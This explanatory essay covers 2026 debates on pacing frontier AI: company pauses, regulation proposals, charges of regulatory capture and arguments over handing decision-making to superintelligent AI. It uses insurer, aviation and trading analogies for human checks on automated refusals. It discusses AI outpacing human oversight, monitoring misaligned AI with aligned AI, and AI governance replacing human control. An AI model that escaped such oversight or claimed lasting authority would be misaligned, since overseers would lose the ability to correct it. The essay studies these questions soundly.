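Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision against it in November. In the game, a firm that promises to pause alone agrees to accept 4 while its rival earns 14, and it has to keep that promise when doing so puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

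Companies held back briefly during the year. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" that it did not quantify. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the news site TechCrunch connected the pause with a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may have spent some of it on repairs it needed anyway. OpenAI also complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This matters because patient rivals can restrain each other only if they can see what the others do.

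The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did not attribute the delay to any incident. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called it "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google kept releasing new models. Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help build later ones, except in safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

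Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practice can also spread through competition. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and accepts that the race to the bottom is also real. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in.

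It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little. The insurer's doctors might prefer an employer that lets them read the files, but few will know before they join how many seconds they will get to read each one.

### Proposals for common rules

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Starting with tools addresses the weakest part of any agreement, which is detecting violations.

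In September, advocacy groups called for the government, not the companies, to set binding standards and for independent audits to be compulsory. They made the case in a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories. They argued that voluntary openness reveals only what the companies allow.

The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's earlier proposal, made in June, for compulsory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. The proposal would have covered only developers that used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

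His November plan has five parts:

- Frontier developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, an idea that resembles bank supervision.
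- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that a company could cross only if its safety measures had improved to match.

The waiting period is four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed 14 days. The insurers' game would predict this, since a delay hurts a company less when its rivals must wait too. The plan does not specify values for the capability thresholds. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to go further, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules.

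thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. According to thezvi, Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. Access for evaluators has limits too. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, in an exchange that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces.

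OpenAI proposed two principles on 30 November. There should be limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exceeds human intelligence, and these could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

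perplexity = 1 / typical probability the model gives to the word that comes next

A model that gives the correct next word a geometric mean probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. A single number would make a convenient legal threshold if everyone could check it, but OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

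For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This could help the insurer, which can't keep its supplier's models monitorable on its own.

In a letter to Britain's prime minister published the same day, AISI's leaders warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

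According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Many of the letter's figures are the developers' own estimates, and the directors add that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. They plan to publish draft voluntary standards, and note that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to the limits they now set themselves.

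Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's intended guardrails but proposes no penalty. The guardrails include ensuring that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Some American lawmakers think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

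These proposals address the companies that build the most advanced models, not the businesses that use them. Even if all of them became law, the two insurers would still each gain 4 million by dropping their checks. Better-tested models would make drift less likely, but only an insurance regulator, a court or a large customer is likely to ask whether anyone reads the refusals.

### The charge of regulatory capture

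Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

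In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) anticipates the charge of regulatory capture, noting that Anthropic has long argued for regulation even when this drew such accusations. His plan also exempts smaller companies, keeps existing liability and allows stricter state laws, none of which an incumbent seeking protection would obviously want. But by the time a new company was good enough to threaten Anthropic, it would be subject to the rules and have fewer staff to deal with them.

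Anthropic and OpenAI could want common rules whether or not those rules keep out competitors. In the insurers' game, both firms earn 2 million more under a binding rule, so they would support it even if it didn't keep out competitors, and more eagerly if it did. If complying costs every insurer 2 million a year, one earning 10 million can absorb the cost but a newcomer earning 1 million can't. Exempting newcomers solves that problem but lets them undercut the others by leaving refusals unchecked. The regulator could instead scale the number of test files and reviews to the number of claims, so that a small insurer pays less but still has to read its refusals.

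Like the critics, the advocacy groups distrust companies that write their own rules, but they want stronger regulation for that reason. Who sets the thresholds and who pays the evaluators will probably be better evidence of regulatory capture than who supported the law.

### Whether to hand over lasting authority

Rules that keep people in control of AI rest on the assumption that people should stay in control. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The report connected this view with Amodei, who called the idea that he wants to surrender human free will "absurd". In his reply, which thezvi quotes, he wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea".

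Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since antiquity that it makes faster or better decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but would reject autocracy even if it were true, because people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. On this view, evidence that an AI system governs well would not justify giving it lasting power. But he thinks more automation is often desirable for tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

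OpenAI's leaders object that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up control of the future. Altman, quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. Burnham says "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

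Hardly anyone quoted in this dispute openly defends a permanent handover, but they disagree more sharply over whether opposing one will make any difference. The OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations that give more of themselves to AI have tended to succeed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in charge by using aligned AI systems to monitor and contain misaligned ones. thezvi objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. In another post, thezvi writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." The only alternative thezvi considers no worse is not to build superintelligence.

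Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks also becomes harder to draw as the number of tasks grows. Deciding one insurance claim is a task, but a system that decides 10,000 a day, and whose refusals nobody can effectively reverse, in practice sets the policy on who gets treatment.

### The second pilot

Airlines have kept a costly human check for decades, although software flies the aircraft for most of a typical journey. American rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airliners, and large passenger jets elsewhere also fly with two. If a co-pilot costs $200 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, that comes to about $1.33 per passenger per hour, which airlines with thin margins would like to save.

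Aircraft manufacturers have explored letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. Research published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2025 concluded that, with present cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or asleep with nobody there to notice, would have nobody to cross-check decisions, and would sometimes have to leave the controls to use the toilet. The resting pilot might be groggy after being woken for an emergency.

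The burden of proof lay with those who wanted to remove the second pilot, so the agency did not have to prove that flying with one was dangerous. Managers seeking renewal under a strict sunset clause would bear the same burden.

The rule has also been easy to enforce, since anyone can count the people in a cockpit. Crashes are conspicuous, independent investigators publish their causes, and pilots die in them along with their passengers. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect as well as safety. Counting pilots doesn't show that they are paying attention, but airlines must also test their skill regularly in simulators, whereas a signature on a claim file doesn't prove that the person who signed it is skilled.

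Even so, crews have shrunk. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without an engineer, and that job gradually disappeared as airlines replaced their fleets. Regulators allowed airlines and manufacturers to remove human roles, but required them to produce evidence first and applied the result to all of them.

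### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading firms kept a check on orders by automating it instead of relying on human approval. Some American brokers used to let customers' trading programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them, partly because checks took time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in a rule adopted in 2010. Brokers must use automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors before they reach the market. They must also review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Because every broker has to run the checks, none can win customers by skipping them.

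The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still had old code, which the new orders triggered. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market.

The SEC found that 97 internal emails had pointed to an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too. Knight had no control to stop trading when its total exposure passed its limit. In 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million in its first case under the rule.

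So a written rule did not ensure a working safeguard. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, and the loss was a much stronger warning to other firms. Knight needed a rescue within days of the loss and merged with a competitor the next year. The insurer would get no such warning, because its wrongful refusals save it money.

| What helps a rule last | Two pilots | Trading controls | Human checks on AI refusals |
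|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check it | Anyone can count pilots | The SEC can inspect limits and order records | A signature looks the same if nobody read the file |
| Failure is conspicuous | A crash | A large loss within minutes | Ten refusals among 10,000 decisions |
| The operator suffers too | Airline and crew | The firm's own money | Mostly patients |
| Rivals face the same duty | All airlines in the market | All brokers with market access | Only if a regulator imposes it |

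Rules that bind competitors are more likely to work for some other uses of AI, such as running power grids, because a blackout is as easy to notice as a crash and everyone knows which company runs the grid. Such rules are harder to apply to armies, which conceal their methods from the rivals who would have to verify any agreement. The companies that build frontier models are also hard to observe, because they increasingly use their strongest systems internally for months before anyone outside can test them.

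An insurance regulator could supply some of the missing conditions by requiring ordinary software, outside the AI system's control, to hold every refusal of urgent treatment until a doctor has recorded a decision. Like a trading limit, this control would be inexpensive and open to inspection. Planting test files among the real ones would reveal whether the doctors were reading them. An insurer that wanted to remove the doctors would first have to show, on claims the regulator chose, that patients would be no worse off without them.
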